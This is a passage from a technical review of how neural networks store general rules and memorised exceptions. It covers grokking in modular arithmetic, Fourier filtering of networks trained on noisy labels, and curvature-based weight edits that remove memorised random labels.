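The last of these matters because looking at saved copies of a network from different stages of training would be much easier than running a sampler. In Vaintrob's account, training tends to find circuits with low complexity first, whatever their efficiency. Of the three invented circuits, it would then find the quotation first, then the irregular verbs, then the regular rule, which is the reverse of their order by efficiency. In modular addition, a network memorises its training data first and can learn the general circuit long afterwards. Tempering also removes the memorised answers first. Low complexity doesn't guarantee early learning, however, since gradient descent may never find the short circuit for parity.

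### Whether "most general" picks out one algorithm

In an earlier essay, Vaintrob suggested that adding noise until the loss reaches a chosen level leaves a "maximally general" algorithm with that loss. A reader objected that more than one algorithm may fit this description, because one model might combine some very general circuits with some memorised ones, while another has many moderately general circuits.

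In the example above, the regular rule and the table of irregular verbs have a total complexity of 1,000 bits and a total gain of 2.4. A second program might have four narrower rules, each covering one group of verbs, with a complexity of 250 bits and a gain of 0.6. Its totals are the same, so both programs are at the same point on the rate-distortion graph. But if the programmer lowers her limit to 350 bits per unit of gain, the first program keeps its regular rule, while the second loses all four rules because each one needs about 417 bits per unit.

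The objection is strongest against the curve, which shows how small a program can be but not which program it is. It applies more narrowly to tempering, which starts from one trained network and samples only nearby weights. Another participant in the discussion suggested that even then, a network might have two fragile circuits, and each sample might lose one or the other but not both. An experimenter would then need to look at many samples, because their average would describe a network unlike any of them.

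### Which patterns in text the learning coefficient can detect

Whereas Vaintrob's theory starts from the network's circuits, Chen and Murfet start from the text and ask which of its patterns can affect an estimate of the learning coefficient. They arrange the probabilities of text in a matrix, with a column for each context and a row for each possible continuation, and give common contexts more weight. They then apply singular value decomposition, which extends eigenvectors to matrices that need not be square. It splits the matrix into a sum of modes. Each mode consists of a list of contexts, a list of continuations that tend to follow them, and a singular value that gives the mode's strength.

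In the simplest case, a context always has the same continuation, and that continuation follows no other context. The pair then forms its own mode, whose singular value is the square root of how often the context occurs. If the context occurs once in 10,000, the singular value is 0.01, and if it occurs once in a million, the singular value is 0.001. When many contexts share a continuation, they can form a single, stronger mode.

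Chen and Murfet computed the 100 strongest modes for samples of 15,000 to 25,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text. With single tokens as contexts, the strongest mode (singular value 33.89) consisted mainly of a comma or full stop after words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly". With two-token contexts, the seventh mode (46.18) was "to" after phrases such as "in order" and "in response", and the sixteenth (22.45) was a closing bracket after an opening bracket and a Roman numeral.

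These look like patterns of grammar and layout rather than stored items, but the method made this result likely. The researchers dropped sequences that occurred fewer than 5 to 20 times, depending on length, and examined only the strongest modes, which would have excluded any rare memorised text. They also left out the weighting by context frequency, so their singular values cannot be compared with those in the theory, which never exceed 1. Even with the weighting, memorised text that is common, such as a licence, would have a strong mode.

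Their main result is a theorem. Remove all the modes weaker than some cutoff, and take the nearest valid probability distribution. If the network is nearly insensitive to the difference between the original and simplified text, then estimates of the learning coefficient from the two will be close. Two numbers define "nearly insensitive": A limits how much the difference changes the gradient of the loss, and B limits how much it changes the loss itself. For a sampler with a constant step size and a large enough sample, the estimates probably differ by less than

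nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

Q limits how steeply the loss changes with the weights, M limits how quickly its gradient changes, and γ is the strength of the pull keeping the sampler near the trained weights. For a language model with 6.9 billion weights, the researchers used nβ = 10 and γ = 300. If Q is 10 and M is 20, the bound is 10A + 20B, so the two estimates would differ by less than 0.3 when A and B are both 0.01.

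With these settings, however, the theorem requires M to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large language models, and the figure they cite for a small image network is about 150. They also give only a plausibility argument that networks are insensitive to weak modes. For example, a network with room for a limited number of word pairs should have almost no gradient towards learning the rest. They report no experiment in which they remove modes and compare the two estimates.

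The formula does support the main idea of tempering. The bound contains β as a factor, so at a lower temperature, A and B must be smaller to keep the estimates equally close. The cutoff therefore has to let in weaker modes. Chen and Murfet describe temperature as a dial for resolution, with a colder sampler able to detect rarer word pairs. In the language model studies they reviewed, researchers chose a temperature that worked but did not study the effect of varying it.

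### Structure that a limited observer can extract

Finzi and colleagues add a limit on computing time to the two-part code. Among all programs that run within T steps, let P* be the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to describe the data using it. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy. For the addition table with 1,000 random errors, the epiplexity is about the length of the rule, and the errors account for nearly all of the roughly 12,000 bits of entropy.

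The time limit changes what counts as a rule. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. With unlimited time, an observer could find the seed and describe the whole sequence in a few bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with limited time, the sequence has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. A model with realistic computing power could therefore only memorise the sequence, even though a short rule generated it.

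They demonstrated the same effect with cellular automata, which are rows of cells containing 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries defines the whole process. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens of data for each of three such tables:

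| Automaton | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | low | low | quickly levels off |
| Rule 30 | high | almost none | does not improve |
| Rule 54 | medium | high | keeps falling slowly |

All three tables are equally short. For a model of this size, rule 30's output is no different from planted noise, but rule 54 produces recurring shapes whose movements and collisions the model can learn to predict.

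In another experiment with rule 54, more computing power at first led to higher epiplexity, presumably because the model learned to handle more kinds of shape and collision. Past a certain point, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned the short rule and was applying it repeatedly. For the same data, the best model can therefore need many special cases at one level of computing power and a single rule at another. The researchers expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data.

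No one can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The simpler method takes the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. If a model trains on a billion tokens with an average loss of 3.2 bits per token and a final loss of 3.0, the estimate is 0.2 billion bits, or 25 megabytes. This method is not rigorous, and its estimates are typically several times larger than those from a stricter method, which trains a second model on text generated by the first. The two methods tend to rank datasets similarly, and the stricter one is typically 2 to 10 times slower.

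Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method, with models of up to 160 million weights, to compare web text, chess games and small images. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. It was highest for web text and lowest for images, where over 99% of the information counted as random. The researchers also trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but raised the epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the models trained with the position first did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This suggests that epiplexity captures something reusable, though the researchers stress that it measures the amount of structure, not whether that structure will help with any particular task.

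Epiplexity also doesn't separate rules from stored items that recur often. An item that occurs only once adds almost nothing to epiplexity, because storing it doesn't help to predict any other text. But if a licence appears thousands of times, the shortest description stores its text once, as part of the model, and those bits count as structure just like the bits of a grammatical rule.

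## Experiments on arithmetic with wrong answers mixed in

Modular addition with wrong answers planted in the training table is a good test of any method for separating rules from memorized items, because the experimenter knows both the rule and the exceptions. In one experiment, researchers recovered a nearly perfect addition rule from a network trained on a table in which 80% of the answers were wrong, but only because they already knew what the rule would look like inside the network.

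### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on parts of tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about numerical order. With half of the division table as training data, it got nearly all the training answers right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little generalisation before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all the held-back answers right. Generalisation that arrives long after a network has memorised its training set is now called grokking.

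Power and colleagues also added errors to the training data by giving up to 3,000 equations the answers to other equations. The networks always ended up fitting the whole training set, including the errors. Up to about 1,000 errors had little effect on how much training data the networks needed to generalise. A network can therefore learn a simple function plus a long list of exceptions, but these tests of behaviour did not show where in the weights it stored either.

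Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table for a clock with P = 113 hours. They used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The network generalised after about 10,000 passes over the training data. They worked out the method it had learned, then measured how much of that method was present at earlier points in training. The network first memorised the answers, then gradually built the general method. For thousands of steps it contained much of this method but still answered new questions badly. Test accuracy jumped only in the last stage, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

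The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation similar to the ranking in the previous section. The memorising circuit and the general circuit compete, and weight decay favours the one that produces its outputs with smaller weights. This explanation predicted that a network that generalises would go back to memorising if it was trained further on less data, and experiments confirmed this effect, called "ungrokking".

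### How a network adds with waves

If the numbers from 0 to P − 1 are placed around a circle, each number is an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles, with a full turn leading back to the start. The network has to do this using only multiplication, addition and a simple non-linear function.

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron has three lists of weights, with one entry per number on the clock. List u is for the first input, v for the second and w for the answer. Given the question a + b, the neuron computes u_a + v_b and applies its activation function. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by w_c and adds the product to the score of c. The network's answer is the c with the highest score.

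Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, give the derivation for an activation function that squares its input. Suppose that all three lists are waves of the same frequency ω, meaning that they go through ω cycles between 0 and P:

u_a = cos(2πωa/P + φ_u)

v_b = cos(2πωb/P + φ_v)

w_c = cos(2πωc/P + φ_w)

The phases φ set where each wave starts. Squaring u_a + v_b produces the product 2u_a v_b, among other terms. A product of two cosines can be rewritten using the sum and the difference of their angles, so 2u_a v_b contains cos(2πω(a + b)/P + φ_u + φ_v). Multiplying this by w_c and using the same identity again gives the term

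½ cos(2πω(a + b − c)/P + φ_u + φ_v − φ_w).

If φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, the phases cancel, and the term has its maximum when c equals a + b on the clock, whatever a and b are. Otherwise the maximum is in the wrong place. On a 12-hour clock with ω = 1, a mismatch of a quarter turn moves it by three hours, so for 9 + 5 the maximum is at 5 instead of the correct answer, 2. The other terms in the expansion still contain phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so across many neurons these unwanted terms nearly cancel while the useful ones add up.

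In practice, the network needs several frequencies, because answers that are neighbours on a single wave get almost the same score. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For an answer that is 8 too high, the wave with frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With equal weights, the five waves together give that answer only 1.4, against 5 for the correct one.

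Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the network. When they removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five waves, which cut the test loss to about a fifth of its original value. The components outside the five frequencies had apparently been making performance slightly worse.

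### Neurons for the rule and neurons for the errors

Doshi and colleagues applied the wave analysis to networks trained with some wrong answers. The networks had 500 hidden neurons and trained on half the addition table for P = 97, with random labels on 35% of the training examples. Without weight decay, they fitted nearly all the wrong answers and also got nearly all the held-back questions right.

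To find out what each neuron did, the researchers scored its periodicity using the inverse participation ratio. For each of the neuron's three weight lists, they calculated the share of squared strength in each Fourier component, squared these shares and added them up. The result is 1 if one component has all the strength, and about 0.01 if 97 components share it equally. The neuron's score is the average of its three results.

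The periodicity scores fell into two clusters. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network steadily reproduced fewer of the wrong answers while its accuracy on new questions stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, the network kept the wrong answers and lost the ability to answer new questions. This is some of the clearest evidence for the separable view in the literature on small networks.

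With enough weight decay, the network gave the true answer even to training questions with wrong labels, so its training accuracy settled near 65% while its test accuracy was 100%. The scores the network gave to possible answers help explain this. Without weight decay, it scored the wrong label slightly above the true answer on a mislabelled question, though both scores were high. Weight decay lowered the wrong label's score until the true answer scored higher.

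Even here, the two groups of neurons did not have fully separate roles. Without weight decay, the less periodic neurons also cancelled some of the unwanted terms left over from the wave calculation. Deleting these neurons changed the test loss but hardly affected which answer had the highest score, so accuracy alone would not reveal this second role.

### Filtering a network trained on mostly wrong answers

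Liu and Lu (2026) made the task much harder in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They used P = 113, with half of the 12,769 table entries for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Their networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 neurons and mostly used the ReLU activation, for which no one has an exact wave solution. They trained for 200,000 passes, using the whole training set at each step.

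At the highest noise level, 80% of the training answers were wrong, which left about 1,300 right answers and 5,100 wrong ones. The rule is still the strongest pattern in the training data because the wrong answers are spread over many different errors. The error is zero in 20% of the examples, while each of the 112 other possible errors occurs in only 0.7% of them.

Large networks fitted all the labels, and at high noise their answers to new questions were poor. To see whether they had learned the rule anyway, Liu and Lu applied frequency filtering, which keeps only the strongest Fourier component of each neuron's weights:

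1. Take a neuron's list of output weights, w, and compute its Fourier transform.
2. Find the frequency with the greatest strength.
3. Keep the part of w at that frequency, and the parts of u and v at the same frequency.
4. Put everything else from the three lists into a second, "residual" neuron.
5. Do this for every neuron, then test the filtered network and the residual network separately.

For example, on a four-hour clock a neuron might have the output weights (2.1, 0.3, −1.9, −0.5). Its strongest component is the slow wave (2.0, 0.4, −2.0, −0.4), which goes into the filtered network. The remainder, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), goes into the residual network. Neither step involves further training.

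When 80% of the labels were wrong, the filtered network could reach nearly perfect accuracy on new questions. The residual network still fitted most of the wrong labels and contributed little to generalisation. Liu and Lu conclude that the full network had learned the rule, but that the weights it used to fit the wrong labels prevented the rule from showing in its output.

Two further checks support this. The phases of the filtered waves approximately satisfied φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, as the derivation requires, and for subtraction φ_u − φ_v = φ_w. The match got worse as the noise increased. Liu and Lu then replaced ReLU with squaring after training, without adjusting the weights. Accuracy on new questions stayed the same or rose, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. Evidently, the stored errors depended more than the rule did on the exact shape of the activation function.

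A test on a transformer gave a less clean result. Liu and Lu kept the 20 strongest frequencies in its final weight matrix and removed the rest. The model then reproduced 36.8% of the wrong labels it had learned, down from 100%, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

They point out two limits of the method. The first is that the outputs of the filtered and residual networks do not add up to the original network's output. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so if the filtered part of a neuron's input is 3 and the residual part is −2, the original neuron outputs 1, while the two separate neurons output 3 and 0. Some of the original network's behaviour comes from the two parts acting together, and the method cannot assign it to either. This matters for the claim that memorisation and generalisation are separate, because splitting the weights cleanly does not cleanly split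 what the network computes.

The second limit is that choosing the filter requires prior knowledge of the task. For modular multiplication, the waves appear only after relabelling the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7. Labelling each number by its exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition on a six-hour clock. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) studied the main directions in which a transformer's weights moved during grokking, and measured the effect of moving along them for each input. The effects formed a single wave for addition, but for multiplication they did so only after this relabelling. For a² + b², which the network also learned, no simple wave pattern appeared with any of the labellings tried.

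### Selecting neurons without knowing the rule

Liu and Lu therefore looked for a method that does not rely on waves. They gave each neuron a "strength", an upper limit on how much it can affect the output:

strength = largest |w| × φ(largest |u| + largest |v|),

where φ is the activation function. They ranked the neurons by strength, tried keeping the top one, the top two and so on, and chose the number that gave the best accuracy on the validation set. Working up from the bottom of the ranking, they also found the smallest group that could still reproduce the wrong labels. (The method is only partly independent of the task, since it needs a validation set with correct answers.)

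In wide enough networks the two groups did not overlap, which seems to support the separable view. Selecting neurons by strength worked about as well as selecting by periodicity for addition, and it also helped with multiplication, where selecting by periodicity made no noticeable difference. But selection improved accuracy much less than frequency filtering did, especially with heavy noise. Filtering only the selected neurons also worked substantially less well than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained useful parts of the rule.

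These results support the entangled view at the level of neurons and the separable view at the level of frequencies. A single neuron can carry both a wave that belongs to the rule and an irregular remainder that helps to store the wrong answers. Deleting the neuron removes both, while filtering removes only the remainder. Doshi and colleagues had more success deleting neurons, but they used a different activation function, a different loss and less noise, and it is hard to say which of these explains their result.

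### Concentrated, but not slow

The frequencies in the rule are not particularly low. A filter that kept only the 13 slowest frequencies would remove all five that Nanda and colleagues found, and the network would fail completely. "Slow" and "fast" also have no fixed meaning for a network that receives numbers as unrelated symbols. If someone renumbers the clock so that hour h becomes 14h modulo 113, addition works as before and the change makes no difference to the network, but the wave that had frequency 14 now has frequency 1.

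In each neuron, the rule uses only one of 56 frequencies. A single wrong answer has equal strength at all of them, like the isolated exception in the earlier discussion of parity, and a list of random numbers has on average only about 2% of its variation at any one frequency. Keeping one strong component therefore preserves the rule and discards most of the noise. Spectral bias, the tendency to fit slow components first, plays no part in this.

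Concentration depends on the choice of components, though. If each table entry were a component, a wrong answer would be concentrated in one component, while the addition rule would be spread over all 12,769.

### Whether networks learn patterns or noise first

If networks always learned patterns before errors, stopping training early would be enough to separate them. The best-known evidence for this order comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), in which Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained image networks on real data and on versions with random labels or random inputs. In one experiment, they trained networks from 100 different starting points for a single pass over the data. With real images, the networks consistently got some images right and others wrong, which suggests they had quickly learned patterns that fit some images better than others. With random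 inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce.

*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, gives the usual explanation that examples with a shared pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the pushes from examples with random labels tend to cancel out. As evidence that networks learn patterns first, it also cites the high validation accuracy they reach early in training on partly mislabelled data.

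Liu and Lu observed the opposite in modular addition. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones, with several training methods and in both small and large networks. The gap was larger when there were fewer wrong labels. They explain it by comparing the progress that each group of examples makes in one step:

progress per example = (group's gradient · total gradient) / number of examples in the group.

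The dot is a dot product, which is large when the two gradients are large and point in similar directions. Suppose there are 950 correct examples with a dot product of 190, and 50 wrong ones with a dot product of 50. The correct group improves more in total, but the average improvement is 0.2 per correct example and 1 per wrong one. Training on the full set at every step repeats the push towards each wrong label. With small batches, a push that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch generally does not help fit those in the next, so the wrong examples' early lead should shrink or disappear.

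The formula is more a description of the early lead than an explanation of it, because a small group also contributes a smaller gradient, so its size alone would not give each member a bigger push.

Liu and Lu also report the effect on the MNIST digits, again with full-batch training. With 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after the first pass, and 6.47% and 46.29% after the second. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because nearly all the matches with wrong labels could be coincidence. A network that gives the true digit 2.86% of the time gives one of the nine other digits 97.14% of the time. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over those nine, it will match 10.8% of them by chance. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second pass.

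That objection doesn't apply to modular addition, where a lucky match is much rarer and the networks went on to fit all the wrong labels. But the modular addition results disagree with Arpit and colleagues less than they seem to. Early in training, the network still answers new questions poorly, so it must be memorising the correct training answers too. The comparison at that stage is between two sets of memorised answers, and the network learns the rule later. Image networks can pick up useful patterns within one pass through the training data, while the pattern in modular addition takes thousands. Whether patterns come first seems to depend on how easily gradient descent can find them and on the batch size, so the order of learning is not a reliable way to separate rules from memorised items.

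### Periodic outputs without periodic embeddings

Many of these experiments examine only a few trained networks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a small transformer, with 11,856 weights, hundreds of times. Changing the number of processor threads changes the order in which a computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. For 49 of 300 random seeds, this change alone determined whether the network generalised. The total hardly changed, with 74 networks generalising under one setting and 81 under the other. A difference between two runs can therefore be caused by rounding alone. Liu and Lu used a single random seed by default, so their exact accuracies deserve some caution, although their main result holds across many network widths.

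Ootani also tested whether networks that generalise contain the expected waves. He trained 42 networks on addition modulo 7 and another 42 on addition modulo 10, then measured how periodic each network's scores for the correct answer were across the whole table. Networks with more periodic scores were more accurate on new questions, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.65 respectively. Ootani notes that this is partly true by definition, because the table of correct answers is itself periodic. Both groups were also unbalanced, with only 3 of the 42 networks failing to generalise modulo 7 and only 5 succeeding modulo 10.

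In these networks, how periodic the embeddings were had almost no relation to how well the network generalised. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each input digit, and in the standard account they lie on a circle. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) found a small model that began to generalise and then switched to memorising while its embeddings were periodic. Periodic embeddings are thus neither necessary for generalisation nor proof of it. A filter that looks for waves in one set of weights could miss a rule that the network computes some other way.

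### From clock arithmetic to language

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking outside arithmetic, in tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. They set up the conditions deliberately, so their results show that grokking can occur with language but not that it occurs in ordinary language models. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the largest models may grok many things at different times during training, which would be hard to see in an average loss.

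The filter has no obvious counterpart for language. Nobody knows in advance how a network's weights will represent the rule for French verbs, and there may be no short formula for it. Doshi and colleagues had the same problem when they moved to handwritten digits. Weight decay still stopped the network from memorising wrong labels, but they had no property like periodicity to identify the general features.

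The stored items are also unusually easy to recognise, because a random wrong answer in an addition table has nothing in common with the rule. A paragraph memorised by a language model still follows the grammar of its language and uses its common phrases. These networks are also trained on the same few thousand examples up to 200,000 times, while a language model is trained on most passages only a few times.

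Finally, each answer in the clock arithmetic table is either the correct sum or a random error, with nothing between a rule and an exception. English verbs like "sing", "ring" and "drink" fall in between, because they break the regular rule for the past tense but follow a smaller pattern of their own. The continuum view is mainly about such cases.

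## Loss curvature and its tests on planted noise

Ranking directions in weight space by loss curvature, unlike frequency filtering, doesn't require the experimenter to know the rule in advance. Curvature measures how fast the loss rises, to second order, when the weights move in a given direction. The hypothesis is that directions with high average curvature carry patterns that many examples share, and those with low average curvature carry what the network has memorised. A short argument and most of the experiments with planted noise support this hypothesis, but one result shows that the argument is incomplete.

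### Curvature and the Fisher information

At the end of training the loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero in every direction. If the curvature in some direction is h, moving the weights a small distance δ in that direction raises the loss by about ½hδ². With δ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.05 if h is 10 and by 0.0005 if h is 0.1. For a network with N weights, the loss has N² second derivatives, one for each ordered pair of weights, which form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them.

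In place of the Hessian, researchers often use the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each direction in weight space. For an input x and a possible answer c, let s_c be the gradient of log p(c | x) with respect to the weights. Then

F = average over inputs of [ sum over answers c of p(c | x) × s_c s_cᵀ ],

where s_c s_cᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of s_c. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, set out how the two matrices are related. The Hessian averages the second derivatives of the loss over the labels in the data, and the Fisher information averages them over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. It therefore needs inputs but no correct answers. A third matrix, the "empirical Fisher", uses gradients for the labels in the training data and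 can differ from both.

In the simplest case, a model has one weight and one input feature x, and chooses between two answers. If it gives one answer probability p, the Fisher information is p(1 − p)x². With x = 1, this is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An example that the model classifies with near certainty therefore contributes very little to the Fisher information, whether its training label was right or wrong.

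### K-FAC and the edit

The Fisher information is too large to compute for most networks. A single weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, so its part of F has 256 trillion entries. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced an approximation, K-FAC, that replaces this table with two much smaller ones. Their aim was faster training. The derivation has three steps:

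1. A weight matrix W receives a list of activations, a, and outputs Wa. Let g be the gradient of the log probability with respect to this output. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then g_i × a_j.
2. Each entry of F is therefore an average of a product of four numbers, g_i a_j g_k a_l.
3. K-FAC replaces this average with (average of g_i g_k) × (average of a_j a_l).

The first average is an entry of a matrix G, and the second is an entry of a matrix A. Then F ≈ G ⊗ A, where ⊗ (the Kronecker product) means that every entry of G multiplies a whole copy of A. For the layer above, G and A have 16 million entries each.

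If u_i is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_i, and v_j is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ_j, then the table u_i v_jᵀ, which has the same shape as W, is an eigenvector of the approximate F with curvature λ_i μ_j. It maps activations along v_j to outputs along u_i.

Merullo and colleagues use these components to edit a layer:

1. Rewrite W in terms of the two sets of eigenvectors. The coefficient of pair (i, j) is C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.
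2. Give each pair the score λ_i μ_j.
3. Keep the pairs with the highest scores until they make up a chosen share of the total.
4. Set the coefficients of all other pairs to zero, and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

As an example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, the eigenvalues of G are 4 and 1, and those of A are 3 and 1. For simplicity, the eigenvectors lie along the axes, so C equals W.

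| Pair | Score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 4 × 1 = 4 | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 | 0 |

The scores add up to 20. To keep at least 75% of that total, the edit has to keep the first two pairs, which have 80%. It deletes the largest weight, 5, because the score ignores the size of the weights. By the second-order formula, deleting a component raises the loss by ½ × score × C². This is 37.5 for the weight of 5, but only 2 for the weight of −1, which the edit keeps. Shrinking the network with the least damage would therefore require a different choice. This edit removes components that have little effect per unit of weight across the data, however large they are.

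### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier studies measured curvature for one example at a time and found that memorised examples are unusually sharp, meaning that a small change to the weights greatly increases the loss on them. This seems to contradict the hypothesis that memorisation lies in directions of low curvature.

Merullo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by averaging curvature over examples. Suppose 100 examples all depend on one shared direction, and each has a curvature of 1 along it. Each example also has a private direction, along which it has a curvature of 10 and the other 99 have none. For any single example, the private direction is ten times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over all 100, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but each private direction has only 10/100 = 0.1, so the shared direction is now the sharper one.

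By the same arithmetic, if 10 of the 100 examples are copies of one text, the private direction for that text has an average curvature of 1, the same as the shared direction. Heavily duplicated text can therefore rank alongside general patterns, as the repeated licence did in the earlier discussion of eigenvalues. The argument also ranks directions without giving a cutoff for which to remove. Each private direction is flat, but together they account for 10 of the 11 units of total curvature in the original example, so an edit would have to keep as little as 9% of the total to remove them all.

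K-FAC can exaggerate the difference between shared and private directions. Dangel and colleagues show that the exact curvature matrix for a layer is a sum of Kronecker products over the examples, which K-FAC replaces with a single product. Suppose that for a private pair of directions, u and v, one example in 100 has a squared gradient of 10 along u and a squared activation of 10 along v, and both are zero for the rest. The exact curvature along this pair is (10 × 10)/100 = 1. K-FAC averages before multiplying, which gives 10/100 × 10/100 = 0.01. For a shared pair, with both values equal to 1 in every example, both methods give 1. The exact calculation therefore gives the two pairs equal curvature, while K-FAC gives the private pair a hundredth of the shared pair's curvature, so the approximation error may help to tell them apart.

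Other measurements fit the idea that shared patterns occupy a few sharp directions. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reviews studies in which most eigenvalues of the Hessian form a continuous mass and a few large ones stand apart. The number of these large eigenvalues often equals the number of classes the network must distinguish.

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained one network on MNIST digits with their real labels and another with fully shuffled labels, until both fitted more than 99% of the training data. In the first layer of the network trained on real labels, 6.4% of the eigenvalues computed from the weights exceeded the range expected of a random matrix, compared with 76% in the network trained on shuffled labels. Memorising arbitrary labels had changed the weights in many more directions. This is indirect support,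 since the size of a weight change is not the same as curvature.

### Removing random labels from an image classifier

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on an 86-million-weight vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. They trained it for 300 passes through the photo collection ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the training images. They estimated G and A from 10,000 training images. They then edited the MLP layers in the first and last of the network's 12 blocks, keeping 75% of the total curvature in each weight matrix.

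For comparison, they edited the same layers by singular value truncation, which keeps the largest components of a weight matrix and needs no data. They kept 5% of the components.

| | Gives the random label | Gives the true label | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Singular value truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

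The first two columns cover only the training images with random labels. After the curvature edit, the network classified these images almost as well as images it had never seen, as expected if it had lost the stored labels and was relying on general patterns instead. As in the modular addition experiments, the network already had this general ability before the edit, but the memorised labels had hidden it.

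The edit did not undo all the harm. An identical network trained without random labels reached 77.2% on the validation images, so the edit recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. (Elsewhere Merullo and colleagues give 68.7% for the unedited network, which would make it about a third.)

Singular value truncation removed just as much memorisation as the curvature edit. Much of the separation in this network could therefore be made using the sizes of the weight components, without measuring curvature. The curvature edit was more precise, scoring 7.6 points higher on true labels and 3.9 points higher on validation images. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a layer's largest components may line up with the main directions in its input, in which case truncation would roughly imitate the curvature edit, but they did not test this directly.

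Two details limit how far the result applies to other networks. The researchers chose the two layers after trying the others and measuring how well each edit worked, which requires some examples known to be memorised. They also trained the network with different amounts of weight decay. With stronger weight decay, the high-curvature and low-curvature directions generally differed more in their response to memorised images, so the clean separation is partly a result of how the network was trained.

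### Which layers, and whose curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test on a network small enough to need no approximation within a layer. They used ResNet-20, an image network with 20 layers, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. They planted two kinds of noise in separate experiments:

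- **Random images.** They added 500 images of pure noise, about 1% of the training set, each with a randomly chosen class as its label. The brightness statistics of each noise image matched those of some class, but not of the one in its label except by coincidence.
- **Flipped labels.** They gave 10% of the real photos a wrong label, chosen evenly from the other nine classes.

In both cases they trained the network until it fitted every training example. They then computed the exact Fisher information for a layer, kept only the part of its weights along the k sharpest directions, and measured accuracy as k increased.

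In the first layer, the network trained on random images behaved as the hypothesis predicts. With about 45 directions, accuracy on both training and test photos was close to its maximum, while the network gave the stored label for fewer than 30% of the noise images, compared with about 10% for guessing. In the last layer, accuracy on all three groups rose together, and no value of k separated them. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the network represents noise images and real photos in the same way by the last layer, so an edit there can't remove one and keep the other.

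This need not conflict with the vision transformer result, where editing the last MLP layer helped, because a final classifier follows that layer. In ResNet-20 the last layer is the classifier itself, and it does the same job for every input, turning a list of features into one of ten classes.

With flipped labels, the separation in the first layer was less complete. Keeping only the sharpest directions removed some of the wrong labels, and the network then gave the true label for many of the mislabelled photos, far more than it would have by guessing.

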